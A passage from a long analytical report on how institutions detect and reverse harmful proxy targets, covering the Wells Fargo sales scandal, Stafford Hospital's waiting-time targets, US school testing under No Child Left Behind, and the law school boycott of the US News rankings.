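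The cheating barely changed the bank's headline figure, which was 6.16 products per household at the end of 2013. Removing every account that consultants found had never received any money would have lowered it to 6.14. Also removing the suspected cases of fake funding and unauthorized credit cards would have changed it by at most 0.04 in any quarter. Bankers had cheated to meet their own daily goals, but an analyst who watched only the overall count would have seen nothing odd.

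Many customers also had little reason to complain. Only 1.7 percent of the accounts that never received any money incurred fees that the bank did not reverse, so someone who hadn't asked for such an account might never have received a bill. This weakens the optimists' first premise, that people who get hurt will notice. Until well into 2015, many of the bank's own risk and legal staff thought the practices did not harm customers, because they counted only financial losses.

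### Twelve years from warning to reversal

Wells Fargo's investigators first noticed a rise in sales misconduct in 2002. Cases of gaming grew from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. In August 2004, a manager in the investigations group reported that employees felt they couldn't meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Two other banks had changed their sales incentives and then dismissed far fewer people for misconduct. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or eliminating its goals.

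The report diagnosed the problem accurately and proposed a workable remedy twelve years early. It went to the chief auditor, an employment lawyer and several others, but Wells Fargo's independent directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up. When a task force wrote to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, that December, it left out the report's findings.

The bank chose to catch and dismiss offenders instead. It eventually fired about 1 percent of the branch bank's workforce each year for sales violations. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this to mean that 99 percent were doing their jobs properly, although the 1 percent included only those who got caught. The bank's auditors rated its controls "Effective" because the bank was finding violations and firing the people responsible. They also judged the pay plans well balanced after reading the documents, without asking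 any bankers how the plans worked in practice.

The regulator, the OCC, did little better. In January 2010 its examiners asked Tolstedt about the 700 whistleblower complaints of gaming. She replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged people to complain. The OCC found no evidence that its examiners then looked for the underlying cause. *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021), a report by the Treasury's inspector general, also criticized the OCC for acting too late.

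In October and December 2013, the Los Angeles Times published articles on sales practices in Wells Fargo's Los Angeles branches. In January 2014, the OCC still told the bank that a "high-level review" had found nothing in its incentive program to encourage aggressive selling. Witnesses recalled that the articles sped up change inside the bank. Managers lowered the sales goals for 2014, but staff still couldn't reach them. The board began to hear about sales practices as a serious risk, but it did not hear how many people the bank had fired.

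The Los Angeles City Attorney sued Wells Fargo in May 2015. On September 8, 2016, he and two federal regulators announced penalties of $185 million, and the board first learned that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people in just over five years. Five days later, Wells Fargo promised to end product sales goals in its retail bank at the start of 2017, as Fortune (2016) reported. Under pressure from Congress, it ended them on October 1, 2016, instead.

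The directors concluded that only abandoning the goals could definitively solve the problem. Judging by their data, publicity and closer monitoring seem to have already reduced it considerably. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, then passed 95 percent in 2016. Allegations of sales misconduct fell from 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 to 958 in the first quarter of 2016, while the goals were still in force. But 958 was over three times the number in the spring of 2007, and growth in the bank's staff accounted for only part of that increase.

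### Keeping the pressure on

Wells Fargo had removed the stakes from its main proxy, but it still had the weak oversight that had let the misconduct spread. In February 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred it from growing until it improved its governance and risk management. The limit was $1.95 trillion in assets, according to The Business Times' *Wells Fargo misses profit estimates on severance costs, shares fall* (2026). Unlike a one-time fine, the cap made Wells Fargo lose more business the longer it took to comply.

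The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after outside reviewers examined the changes. It ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) noted that the work had taken nearly a decade. The OCC also pursued 11 individuals. Eight settled for a total of about $43 million, and the OCC issued its final decisions on the others in 2025.

Wells Fargo's new pay plan had no product sales goals. Banking Exchange reported that the plan relied on customer feedback and how much customers used the bank, and gave more weight to branch results than to individual results. These are still proxies, but a banker can't raise them just by opening an account. The same article cites a survey in which many other banks still used sales volume and cross-selling to set pay, so the scandal changed pay much more at Wells Fargo than at other banks.

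The old pressure may also be returning. CWA's *Wells Fargo Workers Raise Alarm on Toxic Sales Culture in New Report* warned in April 2025, less than two months before the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, that the bank was bringing back high-pressure selling. According to Starling Insights' *Wells Fargo Employees Raise Sales Pressure Concerns* (2025), employees described individual sales targets called "outcomes". A U.S. Senate (2025) letter to the bank reports that workers in 14 states had voted to unionize, citing aggressive sales goals among their reasons. CWA is the union organizing these workers, so it has an interest in the claim, which no regulator has confirmed.

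### Stafford Hospital

The English case involved worse harm and a faster response. In the mid-2000s the government judged National Health Service hospitals largely by waiting times and finances. Hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran Stafford Hospital, also wanted to become a "foundation trust", a status that brought more independence and required sound finances. In 2006–07 it set out to save £10 million and cut more than 150 posts, including nurses.

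The emergency department no longer had enough staff to both meet the four-hour target and treat everyone safely. Doctors sometimes left seriously ill patients to see people with minor complaints who were close to the limit. A nurse, Helene Donnelly, later testified that senior nurses had told staff to falsify waiting times. On the wards, relatives found patients lying in soiled sheets or unable to reach food and water. The trust nevertheless won foundation status in February 2008.

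Mortality statistics published in 2007 showed more deaths at the Mid Staffordshire trust than its mix of patients would predict, and managers responded by looking for errors in the data. Later that year Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital, founded the campaign group Cure the NHS with other patients' relatives. The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated hospitals in England, began an investigation in March 2008. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry describes the commission's report of March 2009 as "highly critical". The trust's chair and chief executive left that month.

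The barrister Robert Francis then led two inquiries, which reported in 2010 and 2013. He found that the trust had pursued waiting-time targets, financial balance and foundation status at the expense of acceptable care. In the second, he also examined why so many outside bodies had missed this. The British rail-safety body RSSB lists "Figures preferred to people" and false reassurance from external assessments among the second inquiry's themes.

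### How many people died

Nobody knows how many patients the poor care killed. The hospital standardized mortality ratio is the number of deaths in a hospital divided by the number expected if similar patients had died at the national rate, multiplied by 100. Mid Staffordshire's ratio was 127, which means 27 percent more deaths than expected. Newspapers used figures like this to estimate between 400 and 1,200 excess deaths over three years. On the day the second inquiry reported, even Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) described failings that "resulted in up to 1200 deaths".

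That wording overstates what the statistic can show. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* explains that an excess death is not necessarily avoidable, and that only the patient's case notes can show whether it was. Poor records can also create an excess. If a hospital doesn't record its patients' other illnesses, the formula underestimates how sick they were. It might then give 1,000 expected deaths instead of 1,270, and a hospital with average care would score 127.

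Six witnesses from the trust blamed the high ratio on recording problems of this kind. The Healthcare Commission found such problems, but it also received 11 alerts about high mortality at the trust, an unprecedented number. The ratio was a useful reason to investigate, but it could not show what investigators would find. The testimony of patients and families is strong evidence of dreadful care, whichever estimate of deaths is right.

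Francis wanted better statistics as well as better care. Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010) reports that his first inquiry called for an independent group to examine how analysts calculate hospital mortality. The article says the inquiry also called for an "impeccably independent and transparent source" of comparative figures, partly because hospitals might be recording illnesses differently.

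### Where the time went

The table applies the four conditions for correction to both cases. It counts years from 2002 for Wells Fargo, when investigators noticed the rise in misconduct, and from 2005 for Stafford, the first year the inquiries covered.

| Condition | Wells Fargo | Stafford Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Internal investigators after 2 years, the press after 11 | Relatives after about 2 years, the regulator after 4 |
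| Independent measure | Consultants' analysis of accounts, begun after 13 years | Mortality ratio after 2 years (disputed), the regulator's investigation after 3 |
| Leverage | City attorney and federal regulators after 14 years | Regulator and ministers after 4 years |
| Chance of rebuilding | Good for accounts and fees, poor for the careers of dismissed staff | Good for standards of care, none for patients who had died |

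Most of the delay at Wells Fargo came between the second year and the fourteenth, when people inside the bank understood the problem but couldn't make its leaders act. In the small model's terms, T was long because the people who recognized the problem weren't the ones with leverage. Tolstedt told one regional manager to stop discussing sales goals with the bank's chief risk officer, and she kept dismissal figures from the board. The problem therefore looked small and under control to the people with authority.

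Stafford's managers also explained away bad news, but they couldn't stop others from publishing the hospital's death rates, and a regulator with the power to investigate was monitoring the figures. This may be why the correction came much sooner than at Wells Fargo, although two cases can't establish it. Patients' suffering was also far more visible to their families than an unused bank account was to its owner.

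### The targets that survived

After the second inquiry, which made 290 recommendations, the government appointed chief inspectors, introduced a new inspection regime and reviewed hospitals with high mortality, according to the Health Foundation's *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report*. In 2014 the government dissolved the trust, and a larger neighboring trust took over Stafford Hospital. These measures made it harder for a hospital to hide bad care behind good figures, but the figures still had consequences for hospitals.

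The four-hour target is still in use. The government lowered it from 98 to 95 percent in 2010. In 2019 the NHS began testing at 14 trusts a replacement based on average waits, but it dropped the idea, and those trusts resumed reporting against the four-hour standard in 2023. Hospitals in England as a whole have not reached 95 percent since 2015, so officials now set lower interim targets, including 82 percent by March 2027 in the 2026–27 planning framework.

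The target also did some good, so this isn't simply a failure to learn. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that it cut deaths among the patients it affected by about 14 percent, even though it distorted some medical decisions. Abolishing the target because of Stafford might therefore have led to more deaths elsewhere. The harder task is to keep the benefit while making sure someone notices when a hospital meets the target by neglecting its patients.

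Public rankings have also come back. Between 2001 and 2005 the government gave each trust up to three stars, mainly for meeting its key targets. In September 2025 NHS England began publishing quarterly league tables of trusts, which rank them on measures including emergency waits and finances. A trust that runs a deficit can't receive either of the top two grades, however good its care. The new tables also include measures of safety and staff opinion that Stafford's managers were never judged on. But twelve years after an inquiry described what the hospital had sacrificed to cut waiting times and balance its budget, the tables again tie trusts' public reputations, and potentially managers' jobs, to those two goals.

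### Harm without a scandal

Both corrections depended on victims who could come forward. Bailey knew how her mother had been treated, and a Wells Fargo customer could show a card she had never ordered. Likewise, the English students who protested against an exam-grading algorithm in 2020 could see that their own grades had been lowered. If institutions had pursued different measures, a person might have had a slightly better doctor or slightly more honest news, but that person has no comparable evidence to show a journalist.

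Investigators also need a way to trace the harm to its source. Wells Fargo's records linked each suspicious account to a date and a branch, and usually to an employee. If many systems each contribute a little to a bad outcome, every operator can plausibly blame the others. Even a clear culprit may escape if no authority has the power to act. Wells Fargo's history suggests that an authority with that power may not use it for years, until a scandal forces it to.

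AI developers paused some training and held back some releases in 2026 after incidents that outsiders could see. Visible failures can evidently still change what these companies do, but a gradual shift toward the wrong measure may never produce a visible incident.

Comparative statistics can also miss harm that affects every hospital equally. Stafford stood out because other hospitals were doing better. Suppose instead that every hospital adopts the same AI system for deciding which patients to treat first, and the system raises deaths by 5 percent everywhere. The mortality ratio compares each hospital with the national average, so once analysts update that average, expected deaths also rise by 5 percent. Each hospital's ratio is then the same as before, and no alert goes off.

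## Reversal by legislation: US school testing since 2002

The main independent measure of American schooling is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students across the country and reports results that analysts can compare over many years. Unlike the hospital mortality ratio, it can show a decline when every school gets worse at once.

NAEP became especially important after January 2002, when President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act. The act made state test scores the main proxy for how well a school taught its students, and imposed federal sanctions on schools that fell short. Congress abandoned those sanctions in December 2015, though no single scandal forced it to. By then the rules had become almost impossible to satisfy, and most states had permission to ignore them.

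### How a school passed or failed

States had to test students in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. Each state chose its own tests and pass mark, called "proficient". According to Education Week's *Every Student Succeeds Act Explainer*, states took a baseline from the 2001–02 school year and set benchmarks that rose to 100 percent proficiency by spring 2014. A school that met the current benchmark had made "adequate yearly progress".

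Whatever a school's average, every sizable group of students, such as low-income students, students with disabilities or those still learning English, had to meet the benchmark in both subjects, and at least 95 percent of each group had to take the tests. Legislators wanted to stop schools from using some students' high scores to hide the neglect of others.

The sanctions applied to schools that received Title I money, federal aid for educating disadvantaged children. After missing its targets for two years in a row, a school had to let students transfer. After three years it also had to offer free tutoring, and after four it had to take stronger action, such as replacing staff or the curriculum. A school that kept missing its targets eventually had to restructure, for example by becoming a charter school or accepting a state takeover.

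### Why failure became nearly universal

A school with five groups of students had to meet 10 separate proficiency targets. If it had a 95 percent chance of meeting each one, and the results were independent, its chance of meeting all 10 would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The real chance would be higher because results within a school tend to rise and fall together. But a diverse school still had more ways to fail than a uniform one with the same average.

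The 2014 goal of making every student proficient was far harder. If each of 100 students independently has a 99 percent chance of reaching proficiency, the chance that all of them will is only about 37 percent. States softened the rules with statistical margins and a provision called "safe harbor", which let a group pass if the share of its students below proficient fell by a tenth in a year. A school that began with 40 percent of its students below proficient and did this every year for 12 years would still have about 11 percent below.

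Education Week (2011) cites critics who had argued as early as 2004 that the goal made failure certain for schools. But many states had scheduled small increases in their targets at first and steep ones near the deadline, so most of the failures came later. In 2011 Education Secretary Arne Duncan warned that 82 percent of schools might miss their targets that year. The actual share was about half.

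States could also make the goal easier by lowering their pass marks, as policy experts complained in *NCLB Accountability* (Camera, 2014). The law therefore gave them a reason to weaken the proxy they were supposed to meet. Once ordinary schools and very bad ones both counted as failing, officials could no longer use the label to identify which schools most needed help.

### Real gains in mathematics

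The pressure did produce some learning. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already punished schools for poor results before 2002 with states that did not. The new law changed much more in the second group, so if it improved learning, scores there should have risen further above their earlier trend. They used scores from NAEP, a test that carried no sanctions for schools.

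They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, particularly among traditionally low-scoring groups, but no evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading. Camera reports that two other economists, Thomas Ahn and Jacob Vigdor, found some of the sanctions beneficial.

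These gains may not have reached the students furthest behind. A school got credit only when a student crossed the proficiency line, so a small gain that took a student over the line counted for more than a large gain that didn't. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that testing pressure in Chicago raised scores in the middle of the range but did little for the lowest achievers. But Dee and Jacob found gains nationally among low scorers in fourth-grade mathematics. Schools evidently responded differently to the incentive to neglect the weakest students.

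### Scores that rose on only one test

Score inflation happens when results on a high-stakes test improve more than students' knowledge of the subject. The testing expert Daniel Koretz and his colleagues found a clear case before No Child Left Behind. A large school district had replaced its usual test with a similar one, and third graders' mathematics results fell by about half a school year. Within four years, third graders' results on the new test had climbed back to the old level. The researchers then gave a sample of students the original test, which teachers no longer prepared them for. These students did about half a year worse on it than earlier students had, because the improvement was specific to the test the district was using.

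Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared state tests with NAEP and found "considerable" score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. He also compared individual questions on the two tests in Texas and found that differences in format and skills tested accounted for the extra improvement on the state test in fourth grade, but not in eighth. Some of what looks like inflation may therefore be real learning of material that only one test covers.

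If a state's scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations on its own test and 0.1 on NAEP, four fifths of the gain has not carried over to NAEP. Comparing proficiency rates would be misleading, because NAEP's cutoff for proficiency is higher than most states'. If 80 percent of a state's students are proficient on its own test and 35 percent are on NAEP, the state may simply have a lower cutoff.

NAEP is hard to game because only a sample of students takes it, each student answers only some of the questions, and no school gets a score. No Child Left Behind also required every state that took Title I money to participate in NAEP's fourth- and eighth-grade reading and mathematics tests every two years. Congress therefore provided an independent measure along with the proxy.

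Some states acted on the comparison. Mark White, a Tennessee legislator who chairs the board that oversees NAEP, told The 74 (*A year ago, experts worried about NAEP's future*, 2026) that in 2011 his state compared its results with NAEP's and saw that its standards were inadequate. Tennessee had become the country's fastest-improving state by 2013. But officials can also dispute an unwelcome result. When Florida's reading scores fell sharply in 2024, its education commissioner, Manny Diaz Jr., blamed an unrepresentative sample of schools and a switch to digital tests taken on the schools' own devices.

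### Less history, and the cheating in Atlanta

A school could raise its reading and mathematics scores by taking time from everything else. In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, a research group, 62 percent of districts said they had increased elementary school time for the two tested subjects since 2002. About 44 percent had cut time from science, social studies, art, recess or other parts of the day, by an average of 145 minutes a week. Schools could do this without breaking any rules, and the test scores would not show what children had missed.

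In 2011, state investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined. They implicated 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed. Some had erased students' wrong answers and filled in the right ones. Many of those who spoke to investigators described a culture of fear around the district's targets, which were stricter than the federal ones. A jury convicted 11 educators of racketeering in 2015.

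NAEP results did not reveal the cheating in Atlanta. The city's NAEP scores had also risen, which suggests that some of its students really were learning more. Reporters at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution noticed improbable jumps in scores on the state test, and an analysis of erasures then showed far more answers changed from wrong to right than chance would produce. A low-stakes test can show that a state's gains are exaggerated, but identifying who falsified them requires other evidence.

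### How the coalition formed

Congress was supposed to renew the law in 2007 but could not agree on how. In 2011 the Obama administration began offering states waivers from its main requirements, and more than 40 states had them by October 2014 (Klein 2014, *Where Do We Stand on NCLB?*). A state with a waiver no longer had to get every student to proficiency by 2014, but it had to adopt demanding standards and, in most cases, use growth in student test scores when evaluating teachers. The waivers reduced the pressure on schools but increased it on individual teachers.

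Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 because it would not require districts to use state test scores in teacher evaluations. Once the original rules applied again, nearly nine in ten of its schools missed their targets.

Parents also weakened the system by keeping their children out of the tests. In New York, about 20 percent of eligible students in grades 3 to 8 refused the state tests in 2015, up from around 5 percent a year earlier. Their parents objected to the amount of testing, the new teacher evaluations and the Common Core, a set of academic standards that most states had adopted. With so many refusals, the state fell short of the 95 percent participation rule and its scores became less representative.

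By then the law had opponents on both sides of politics. Many conservatives wanted the federal government to stop directing local schools, while teachers' unions objected to judging schools and teachers by test scores. Civil rights groups defended annual testing because they feared that without it, states would hide how badly they served poor and minority children. The resulting compromise, the Every Student Succeeds Act, passed the Senate 85 to 12 and the House 359 to 64.

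The law was probably easier to correct because so many schools failed under its rules. If the failures had remained limited to a small number of poor schools, suburban parents and most governors would have had little reason to want the rules changed. Even so, Congress did not correct the law until 13 years after it began, eight years after a revision was due.

### What Congress removed and what it kept

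| | No Child Left Behind | Every Student Succeeds Act |
|---|---|---|
| Annual tests | Reading and mathematics in grades 3–8 and once in high school | The same |
| Results for separate groups | States must publish them | The same |
| Goal | Every student proficient by 2014 | Each state sets its own |
| Schools that must improve | Title I schools that miss their targets two years in a row | At least the lowest-performing 5 percent of Title I schools, high schools that fail to graduate a third or more of their students, and schools with struggling groups |
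| Remedy | A federal sequence of sanctions | States and districts choose |

The new act removed the federal sanctions formula, but not all the stakes. A state with 1,000 Title I schools must still identify at least 50, even if every school improves. The act also partly replaced the proxy, since states must now include at least one other indicator of school quality. Many chose chronic absence. Tests and other academic measures must still carry much more weight.

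States still give the tests. The New York State Education Department's *State Education Department Releases Preliminary Data on English Language Arts*, which announced the state's 2026 results, notes that federal law requires the tests. The federal government excused every state from testing in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, but restored the requirement the next year. More recent waivers have left it in place. Iowa received a waiver in January 2026 that lets it combine several streams of federal money, but its students still take the annual tests.

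Massachusetts went further in removing the stakes for students. In November 2024, about 59 percent voted to end the rule that students must pass the state's tenth-grade tests to graduate from high school. The state's largest teachers' union led the campaign. Students still take the tests, and a council appointed by the governor has proposed new end-of-course assessments as part of a replacement.

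Removing the stakes may make the Massachusetts scores more informative, because teachers have less reason to drill students for the test. But some students may stop trying, and scores could then fall even if students learn as much as before. The 74 quotes the education consultant Dale Chu raising the same doubt about NAEP's 12th-grade results, though Lesley Muldoon, who runs NAEP's governing board, disagrees that motivation is a problem.

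### Whether students recovered what they had missed

National scores did not generally recover after 2015. NAEP's main reading and mathematics scores peaked around 2012 and 2013 and then fell, according to Schwartz's *Reading and Math Scores Rise for Younger Kids, Stall for Teens* (2026). NAEP's separate long-term trend test has used many of the same questions since the 1970s. Thirteen-year-olds' mathematics scores on it rose 21 points from 1978 to 2012, but most of that gain has since disappeared, according to NPR's *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (2026).

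The new act can't have started a decline that began before it passed. The waivers are a more plausible cause, because they eased the pressure on many schools just as scores peaked. If they contributed to the decline, some of the earlier gains were real and lasted only while schools were under pressure. But budget cuts after the 2008 recession, new academic standards and the spread of smartphones came at around the same time. Schwartz notes that NAEP measures what students know and isn't designed to explain why that changes.

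Nine-year-olds improved in both subjects in 2025, and the lowest achievers improved most. The nine-year-olds had been four when the pandemic began, so it disrupted less of their schooling, and many states had changed how they taught early reading. Thirteen-year-olds made no significant progress.

It is harder to tell what happened in the subjects that schools had squeezed out. Average scores on NAEP's eighth-grade civics test fell by two points in 2022, the first decline in its roughly 25-year history, but the pandemic could explain that. The next civics and US history results are due in summer 2027, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Assessment Schedule* (2026). The schedule lists no writing test through 2032, and NAEP's last published national writing results are from 2011. If students' writing suffered while schools concentrated on reading and mathematics, no current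 national measure would show whether it has recovered.

Children also read less for pleasure. NPR reports that in 2025, 14 percent of 13-year-olds said they read for fun every day, down from 35 percent in 1984. The decline began long before No Child Left Behind, so testing can't be the only cause, but ending the federal sanctions did not reverse it.

### NAEP after the 2025 cuts

Schools and states have little control over NAEP, but it depends on the federal government for funding and staff. The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the US Department of Education, runs the tests through contractors. In March 2025 the department cut so many jobs that the center had three employees left, according to Education Week's *Dramatic Cuts to Ed. Data Programs Will Have Far-Reaching Consequences, Researchers Warn* (2025). Adam Gamoran, who had been nominated to lead the center's parent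 institute, told The Hechinger Report that such a small staff couldn't run NAEP to a high standard.

The department soon reversed some of the cuts. In March 2025 it had judged that the parent institute needed only 20 of its 192 staff, but by September it had found that important skills were missing and begun hiring again, according to *Institute of Education Sciences* by GAO, Congress's investigative arm. NCES had 12 staff in January 2026, down from 104 a year earlier. The institute hired at least nine people between September 2025 and May 2026, seven of whom work on NAEP, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says*.

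Much of the lost knowledge may be hard to replace. Grim, Snyder and Arora (2026), in *No One to Hand It To*, surveyed 91 people who had left NCES and received 71 replies. More than two thirds said they had known things about their work that at most one or two colleagues also knew. Staff had ten days' notice before the department shut off their access, and many had nobody to train as a successor. Grim and colleagues work for a nonprofit that employs former NCES staff, so they have an interest in showing that this expertise matters. Some of it might still be recovered, since more than four in ten respondents said they would or probably would return to a rebuilt center.

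In *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (Lieberman, 2026), a department spokesperson defended the restructuring and said that GAO had overlooked the institute's successes. Martinez and Provasnik (2026), in *A Vision and Strategy for Remaking the National Center for Education Statistics*, argue that outdated structures and limited resources had held NCES back for years before the cuts. In November 2026, a federal judge criticized the department for explaining the staff cuts with only a one-page organizational chart, but ruled that the court lacked the authority to undo them.

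NAEP has survived better than Gamoran feared. Students took the 2026 tests between January and March. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026) records early indications that participation raised no substantial concerns, although states reported some refusals in eighth grade. Reading and mathematics results are due in early 2027. Students used their schools' own devices this time, so NCES needs experienced statisticians to separate the effect of the new equipment from any real change in learning.

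The governing board has also partly reversed its own cuts to testing. In April 2025 it dropped about a dozen planned assessments to save money, and K-12 Dive lists science, history and writing tests among them. In May 2026 the National Assessment Governing Board (2026) restored some of these and offered states new results in civics, science and 12th-grade reading and mathematics. Muldoon told The 74 that the expansion needs no extra money if Congress keeps NAEP's budget at $193 million, but the administration has asked for $137 million. The next long-term trend test will not take place until 2033.

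New York can use the 2026 NAEP results to investigate a steep fall in reading scores on its own tests that year in grades 3 to 5. *New York finds no errors in steep reading score drops* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that the state's review found no mistakes in the process or calculations but could not identify a cause. The state's scores alone can't show whether children became worse readers or the test changed in a way the review missed. NAEP tested a sample of the state's fourth graders in the same school year. If their scores also fell sharply, children probably did become worse readers. If their scores held steady, the state should re-examine its test.

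## Reversal by joint withdrawal: the US News rankings

Congress could rewrite its testing law because it had attached the sanctions itself, but nobody has that authority over the ranking of American law schools that U.S. News & World Report (US News), a private publisher, has produced since 1990. A school's rank matters because applicants, employers and alumni care about it, and no legislature can make them stop. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard tried to escape the ranking by refusing to supply data, and about 60 others eventually joined them.

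### What the ranking rewarded

Before the boycott, 40 percent of a school's score came from surveys in which deans, professors, lawyers and judges rated law schools. Another 20 percent came from new students' college grades and admission test scores, mainly the LSAT. Spending per student counted for 10 percent. Most of the rest depended on graduates' employment, debts and results on the bar exam, which they must pass to practice law.

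The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students for their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), and found that schools had reorganized much of their work around this formula. Many schools shifted scholarship money toward applicants with high scores, who raised the median. Some put weaker applicants in part-time programs, whose students US News did not count at the time, or admitted them as second-year transfers, whose scores never counted. Schools also mailed glossy brochures to the people who filled in the reputation surveys.

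Some schools changed their reporting too. In 2005 the New York Times described how the University of Illinois law school had reported spending $8.78 million on legal databases. This was the databases' supposed market value, and the school had paid about an eightieth of it.

Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* used data from 1996 to 2003 to show that a school's rank affected both where students applied and whom the school admitted. The effect could reinforce itself, because a school that rose in rank attracted stronger applicants, who then helped its next ranking.

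A dean who disliked all this could do little alone. Rank is relative, so a school that kept awarding aid by need while its rivals competed for students with high scores could fall even if its teaching was no worse. The deans in Espeland and Sauder's study felt unable to ignore a number that applicants, alumni and university presidents took seriously. Refusing to supply data didn't keep a school out of the rankings either. When Reed College refused to fill in the survey for the undergraduate ranking in 1995, US News gave it the lowest possible values for the missing items, and Reed fell from the second quartile to the bottom one.

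### Yale and Harvard stop supplying data

Yale Law School's dean, Heather Gerken, announced the school's withdrawal from the rankings on November 16, 2022. *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report* (Gerken, 2022) objects that the ranking effectively treated graduates on Yale's own public-interest fellowships as unemployed and ignored programs that forgive the loans of graduates in low-paid public service. Gerken argued that the weight on grades and test scores pushed schools to spend millions of dollars on the highest scorers instead of the neediest students. She said only Yale and Harvard still gave aid based entirely on need.

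Harvard Law School withdrew the same day and explained in a statement a flaw in how the ranking measured student debt. Suppose 60 of a school's 100 students borrow $150,000 each, for an average of $90,000 across the class. The school could cut the average to $60,000 by giving every borrower $50,000 in aid. It could achieve the same reduction by replacing 20 of the borrowers with students rich enough to pay in full, but that would exclude the people the measure was supposed to help.

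The University of California, Berkeley, withdrew the next day, and within a week ten of the top 15 schools had withdrawn. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* listed 25 schools in mid-January and 42 by February 10. Derek Muller, a law professor who models the rankings, later counted 62 boycotting schools out of 196, according to TaxProf Blog. Twelve of the top 14 had withdrawn, compared with about 27 percent of the rest.

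Cornell and the University of Chicago were the only top-14 law schools that did not join the withdrawal. Higher Ed Dive reports that Cornell's dean, Jens David Ohlin, agreed that rankings distort academic decisions but doubted that a boycott by some schools would have the desired effect. Chicago's dean regarded the rankings as opinions that his school did not wish to suppress. Spivey Consulting's *List of Law Schools Withdrawing from US News Rankings* (2022) names more than 50 schools that said they would keep submitting data.

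In January 2023 Harvard Medical School began a second boycott. Its dean, George Daley, argued that rankings encourage schools to report misleading data and to divert aid from needy students to high scorers. The medical schools at Columbia, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania soon followed.

The chief executive of US News, Eric Gertler, linked the law schools' boycott to an expected Supreme Court ruling against affirmative action, according to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*. He claimed that some deans wanted to rely less on grades and test scores to get around the ruling. Even if he was right about their motives, the deans' complaints about the formula could still be correct.

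### How the first exits helped the next ones

A school that withdraws from a ranking by itself looks as if it has something to hide. Yale had less to fear from this than any other school, because it had ranked first every year since 1990. Once Yale and Harvard had left and given principled reasons, others could follow without seeming to hide bad figures. In Washington Square News' *As other top law schools boycott US News rankings, NYU stays put* (2022), David Bloomfield, an expert in education law, described a "snowball effect" and said that Yale's withdrawal had given the others cover. New York University joined the boycott within days.

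Yale's rating among deans and professors had slipped from 4.8 to 4.6 out of 5, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Before Pulling Out of Rankings, Yale Law School Took a Hit* suggested that this gave the school a selfish reason to leave. Harvard had recently dropped to fourth in the rankings. But neither school needed US News to tell applicants that it was prestigious, so both could leave at little risk, whatever their reasons.

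Yale's withdrawal gave the most protection to other highly ranked schools. An applicant choosing between Duke and Michigan would find that both had left, whereas most of a middling school's rivals were still supplying data. Of the first 25 law schools to leave, 13 ranked in the top 15 and only three ranked between 52nd and 146th, a range containing about half of all law schools. Four more came from the bottom group, which US News did not rank individually, so they probably had little to lose. When leaving is riskier for some members of a group than for others, the few who can safely go first may lead similar members to follow, but not the majority.

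### A new formula

US News announced changes in early January 2023, less than seven weeks after Yale's withdrawal. Gerken and Harvard both wrote that deans had been raising concerns with US News for years. The withdrawals seem to have achieved more in those weeks than the earlier complaints had, although US News also credited conversations with more than 100 law schools.

US News still had most of the data its ranking used during the boycott, because the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, already required them to publish it. Spivey Consulting's *Answering U.S. News Law School Rankings Withdrawal Questions from 11/16/2022* (2022) identifies spending per student as an important item that US News could not get elsewhere. US News dropped that item and reweighted the others.

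| | Before the boycott | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by deans and professors | 25% | 12.5% |
| Ratings by lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Students' grades and test scores | 20% | 9% |
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 3% | 25% |
| Spending per student | 10% | None |
| Student debt | 5% | None |
| Other measures | 4% | 8% |

US News also agreed to give full credit for graduates on school-funded fellowships, according to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*. Together these changes addressed many of Yale's and Harvard's objections. But Gerken said that seeing how US News made its decisions had "only cemented" Yale's decision to withdraw, Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal* reports.

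The new proxy had its own problems. A school's reputation score barely changes from year to year, but four extra unemployed graduates in a class of 200 lower the employment rate by two points. Muller predicted that schools' scores would bunch together and their ranks would jump around. In 2024 US News began averaging employment and bar results over two years, according to TaxProf Blog's *Did U.S. News Change Its Law School Rankings Methodology* (2024). If chance variation is independent from year to year, averaging reduces it by about 29 percent, but real improvements also take longer to show.

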